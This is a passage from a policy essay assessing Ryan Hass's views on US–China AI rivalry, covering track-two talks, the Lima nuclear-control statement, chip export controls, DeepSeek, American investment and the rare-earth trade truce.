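The paper also warns that the world might split into two technology spheres. Europe, the Americas and Australia would largely use American technology and standards, while Asia, Africa and the Middle East would use Chinese ones. Both countries would lose, because Chinese companies would be left mostly with poorer customers and American companies would face fierce competition in rich markets. Countries have not divided along these regional lines. Japan and India kept Huawei out of their 5G networks, several European countries still use its equipment, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have arranged to buy American AI chips in large numbers. Separation also varies by layer of technology. In 2021 Meltzer found no split in the internet's basic protocols, a wide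 one in the content people can see online, and a growing one in markets and regulation. A Carnegie Endowment report (2022) described a partial decoupling of the American and Chinese technology systems.

Hass and Balin thought Chinese developers had real advantages in government support, plentiful data and a ferociously competitive market. They also listed handicaps:

- uncertain rules on data, and few Chinese companies with a global reach;
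- pressure on companies to serve the Communist Party's needs;
- tighter foreign limits on buying advanced technology;
- state-directed investment that could end in boom and bust;
- the chance that Beijing would one day press firms to buy Chinese components.

The last of these came true in 2025, when Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, according to the *Financial Times*. On data, the paper notes that Google and Facebook each had more users than China had people.

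It makes four recommendations. The two governments should reassure each other by jointly stating that they mean to manage competition over AI and cooperate where both would gain. Americans should keep China's abilities in perspective, since a country that feels it is falling behind will be less willing to exchange lessons. They should also invest in education, immigration and research, for example by making it easier for leading innovators to immigrate. Finally, they should work with allies, including on export controls that limit China's access to technology with military uses. The last recommendation shows that Hass never opposed controls as such. Working with allies is also practical, because cutting off access to a technology works only if every country with a supplier agrees to do it.

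### Why rivals would talk about AI

Hass favors talks for the same reason he doubts broad denial. If America cannot stop China from developing advanced AI, it will have to live with Chinese systems, including military ones, and it has an interest in how China uses them. The 2019 paper describes a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions make the other feel less safe. Automated weapons could make this worse because a clash in, say, the South China Sea could unfold too fast for people to intervene. Hass and Balin therefore wanted the two governments to discuss limits on AI in warfare, and suggested drawing lessons from the negotiations behind the Chemical Weapons Convention.

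The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on AI and security in October 2019. Participants described them at a 2025 Brookings event that Hass moderated, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said that trust was very low, that official contact on the subject was scarce, and that the organizers feared an arms buildup that would lead to a conflict neither country wanted. They limited the talks to the two countries because useful rules on nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and spread from there. By January 2025 the group had met 11 times and discussed how weapons identify targets, how to train and test military systems, and how international law applies to them. The members also found that they used the same words differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published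 in August 2024. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought the talks had built understanding among the experts, but admitted that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need “to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons”. The 2019 paper had raised the general problem of keeping people in charge of military decisions, and Hass's book had listed AI among the subjects for sustained talks.

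It is uncertain how much credit the unofficial talks deserve. Colin Kahl, who led the American group, proudly presented the Lima statement as endorsing a principle the group had agreed on. R. David Edelman, writing in the 2025 Brookings collection, credits both the unofficial talks, which continued when formal engagement had stopped, and quiet official diplomacy. Washington had already committed to human control in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so it was China's position that changed in Lima. The experts probably made the idea familiar in Beijing, and officials then obtained the commitment.

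The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Patricia Kim, in the same collection, describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. A government could keep the commitment and still let AI analyze warning data or recommend targets, which would shape what the human decides. The statement also has no means of verification, and Kim says that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric.

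### The objections, and the talks of 2026

Beijing has often refused to talk or broken off talks. It canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. The two governments held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans used it to complain about China's misuse of the technology and the Chinese to complain about American restrictions. Edelman acknowledges Beijing's “long-cherished aversion” to serious discussion of its nuclear posture, and so finds the Lima statement surprising. The statement shows that China will sometimes agree to a limit that requires it to give up little, but it is weak evidence that China would accept inspections or give up a weapon it wanted.

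When Atwood asked why America should not work on AI with its allies instead of China, Hass talked about reassuring those allies. He could have answered more directly that allies can help America build better systems and coordinate export controls, but they cannot promise that a Chinese officer will stay in charge of a Chinese missile or make a Chinese company put safeguards on its models.

Chan makes a version of that argument in Hass and Chan, where Hass interviews him ahead of Trump's meetings with Xi in Beijing, scheduled for May 14 and 15, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the preparations, and his department had signaled that the two presidents would discuss cooperation against threats from “nonstate actors”, such as terrorists and criminal networks. The agenda in Lima had instead concerned the danger from the two governments' own weapons. Chan thinks cooperation against nonstate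 actors requires no broad trust, because either country could be the victim of a cyberattack or a biological weapon built with AI's help.

He proposes nonbinding safety guidelines for the most advanced models, so that an attacker blocked from using an American model cannot switch to a Chinese one with weaker safeguards, or the reverse. The two governments would also exchange limited information about attempted misuse and set up an emergency hotline. These measures suit models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can see what users ask and block them. They would do less about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release many of their models this way, and once someone downloads a copy, the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back.

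Chan expected Xi to have other aims as well. Xi might want to present China as a leader in setting global rules for AI and to open an official dialogue on its military uses, though Chan doubted that either government would accept binding limits. He also thought Xi might seek a "floor" under the competition, meaning some limit on American efforts to restrict China's AI industry. That would tie safety talks to export controls, which Hass would rather keep apart. Hass told Dollar in 2021 that he hoped the two governments would learn to cooperate on one issue while they fought over another. If Beijing demands access to chips in return for cooperating on safety, Washington will have to decide whether to loosen its export controls in exchange for a hotline and voluntary guidelines.

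## What export controls and American investment have shown since 2021

By the time Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Washington had loosened one of its main chip controls, but six months later it was tightening controls again. Hass's "Stronger" implies that restrictions will slow China little and make it more self-reliant, that American strength at home will decide the contest, and that mutual dependence will keep the rivalry within limits. We now have enough evidence to check each of these predictions.

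### Four years of chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. He said America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories in producing advanced chips. Earlier measures had mostly singled out companies such as Huawei, but these applied to the whole country.

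Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits. Commerce banned one of them, the H800, in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its successor, the H20, then allowed it again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. After meeting Xi in South Korea that autumn, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), officials began reviewing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, with a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. They approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

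Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, then stopped selling them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned days earlier amid allegations about his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. The board brought him back on November 23, and *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that he faces three House committees and a Senate hearing.

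A rule that took effect on November 19 targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that companies use to train leading models.

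The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because officials suspect that chips are being diverted from there to China. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to license chip sales worldwide in tiers, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

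The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. BIS presents the change as closing a loophole that lets companies rent chips they cannot import. But *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a broader aim from the rule's text, which is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. That aim is close to Sullivan's policy and much broader than a "small yard" would allow.

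### Have the controls slowed China?

Hass asked Kyle Chan about the export controls in June 2026 on his podcast, in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026). Chan said the controls limit the chips and computing time available to Chinese laboratories and make it harder for them to train models on the American scale. He said that over the longer term the controls have pushed China to rebuild at home an industry now spread across the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He doubted that any single country had ever tried this.

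DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it first looked, though critics cite it more often than any other episode. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system at reasoning. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million on 2,048 chips, excluding the price of the chips and the cost of earlier experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally until the 2023 ban, so DeepSeek had shown what a talented team could do with somewhat weakened American hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

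Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. R. David Edelman, the other guest on the podcast, said estimates of the lead ranged from three to 18 months. Such comparisons cover released models, but American companies hold back some of their strongest ones.

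Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones partly by drawing on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own. The lag in months also doesn't measure much of the effect of having less compute. A company with few chips may eventually match a rival's model and still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments.

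Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, used that difference in quantity to argue for tighter controls. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, he estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He put Huawei's total output of computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. If he is right, each large sale of Nvidia chips gives China computing power it could not soon produce itself.

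His comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that reach China despite export controls. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Part of their evidence comes from public trade data. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it shipped them. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI machines.

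Ordinary servers fall into the same trade category, so the figures cannot give an exact count. Even a much smaller flow would mean that Chinese progress since 2022 is a poor measure of what strict denial would do, and that strict denial is hard to achieve. As Nanos and his coauthors point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Self-reliance, and the chips China declined

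Beijing was paying for a domestic chip industry long before Sullivan's speech. Its main state investment fund for chips raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last increase was the largest, which fits Hass's view that the controls sped up an existing effort. Edelman said on the podcast that Xi would have called for domestic chips in any case, but might not have found the political support to pay for them if American restrictions had not strengthened the nationalists. He added that “we may never know” whether that support would have existed.

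China has not caught up in chipmaking despite its spending. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

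Chan doubts that Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one, but he thinks they could be good enough for inference, the work of running a model after it is trained. AI agents require huge amounts of inference. Chinese developers are also designing models that get more out of each chip. China could therefore remain behind in training the largest models and still supply most of the AI its own economy uses.

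The H200 case is a better test of Hass's argument that the controls used up leverage over Beijing that Washington might have needed in a dispute over Taiwan. In 2026 Washington offered to let China buy H200s, which would have restored some of its reliance on American chips, but Beijing declined most of the offer. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 each but wanted more computing power. Chinese chips had therefore not made Nvidia's unnecessary, but the government preferred to put up with the shortage.

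The episode supports Hass's diagnosis but undercuts the obvious remedy of licensing sales again. China's dependence on American technology, built through years of ordinary trade, was valuable to Washington, and licenses cannot restore it once Beijing has decided to end it. Advocates of controls can also cite the episode, since a China committed to self-reliance would eventually have limited its purchases whatever Washington did.

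The warning that lost sales would leave American research short of money looks wrong in Nvidia's case. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, because demand elsewhere far exceeded the sales it lost in China. American makers of chip equipment have more reason to worry, since China accounts for a much larger share of their sales.

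Chan recommends a course between broad denial and open trade. He wants America to keep its lead in a few areas, above all cyber capabilities, because China would gain a dangerous advantage if it were first to have a model that could probe American defenses. He also warns that cutting the two countries' developers, scientists and talent off from each other too crudely could backfire. Hass and Balin recommended much the same approach in their 2019 paper, which paired investment at home with controls on military technology. Both proposals face the problem of keeping a "small yard" in AI, since limits on chips restrict much more than the dangerous uses they target.

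### American strength, public and private

Private investment has exceeded 2021 expectations. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers, and in October 2026 *Fortune* put their planned spending for that year at up to about $740 billion. Chan cited estimates that American technology companies would spend a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Edelman suspected that a handful of them had more free cash than the Chinese state could direct at the same goal, though he invited others to check his arithmetic.

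That fits Hass's confidence in American capital markets. But his domestic program also depended on Washington, and there the record is much poorer.

The largest public investment was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, was producing advanced chips in Arizona by the end of 2024, though it still makes the H200 in Taiwan. Hass had been wary of this kind of industrial policy in 2021. The Trump administration took this further in August 2025, when it turned subsidies for Intel into a government stake of about 10 percent.

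The science half of the CHIPS and Science Act came closer to what Hass wanted, but Congress never funded most of it. Congress authorized $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024 and appropriated about $9 billion. For 2026, Trump asked for $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion, but by then the administration had canceled more than a thousand of the foundation's grants. Hass had called for federal spending on research and development to return to historical levels. It was about 1.9 percent of national output in 1964 and has been below 0.7 percent in recent years.

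Immigration policy moved against Hass's advice. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for workers hired from abroad. The H-1B is the main route for skilled foreign workers. The number of new international students fell 17 percent that autumn, according to the Institute of International Education. About 266,000 Chinese students were enrolled in 2024–25, down from the more than 370,000 Hass had counted five years earlier. In May 2025 the administration promised to revoke Chinese students' visas aggressively, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

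America stayed ahead at the frontier of AI anyway, but it is risky to conclude that the public program was unnecessary, because today's leading researchers trained years ago. Many of them came from abroad to universities that depend on federal grants. When Hass asked his guests which country would lead in AI innovation, Edelman chose the United States and put talent first among his reasons, but called it “a resource that could be squandered”. The effects of a cut in research grants or student visas in 2025 would appear in the 2030s.

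Leadership at the frontier is only part of the contest. Chan expects faster Chinese innovation in robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. China has the largest supply chain for sensors, motors and batteries, and robot makers can sell to its factories and use data from them to improve their next designs. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Edelman thinks power comes from spreading AI through an economy, and that America may do this more slowly than China. America also has trouble supplying electricity because new power plants wait a long time to connect to the grid, while China adds capacity quickly.

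Hass mostly asked questions in that conversation. At the end he said he was leaving with “a renewed sense of optimism” about America's capacity to use AI to improve its national condition. His guests had given him good reason to be optimistic about American companies, but much less about the grid or the government.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven of them. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May because it lacked magnets.

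Tariffs had meanwhile climbed to 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. The two governments cut them steeply in May, but within weeks Washington accused Beijing of holding back rare earths and restricted chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts. Both then eased off, but they escalated again in the autumn. Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, China announced rare-earth controls that covered goods made in other countries, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

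At the end of October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended the blacklist extension, while China promised to buy soybeans, pause its newest rare-earth controls and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Hass can fairly say that dependence limited the conflict, since both leaders retreated once the damage became clear. But fear of damage had not stopped either of them from escalating in the first place. Each learned the limit by using the other's dependence as a weapon, which is riskier than the restraint Hass described in 2021.

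China still has economic leverage over the United States. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said Beijing had learned to fulfill its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington hardens its position. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counts the easing of American technology restrictions among China's gains. Huang had also lobbied for the H200 sales, so China's leverage over rare earths may not be the only reason Washington allowed them.

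The November chip rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had already protested and vowed to retaliate against such restrictions, yet the meeting went ahead and the truce held. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, and the two leaders are expected to discuss an extension in Miami in December. Mutual dependence seems to have limited tariffs and embargoes without preventing new, less severe restrictions.

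That ceiling depends on shortages that both governments are trying to end. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China's dominance in magnets should outlast the present truce, as should America's lead in AI chips.

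Even so, new ties are forming. Chan told Hass that many American developers like Chinese open-weight models and that Chinese developers like Claude. Edelman said some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but used them because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.
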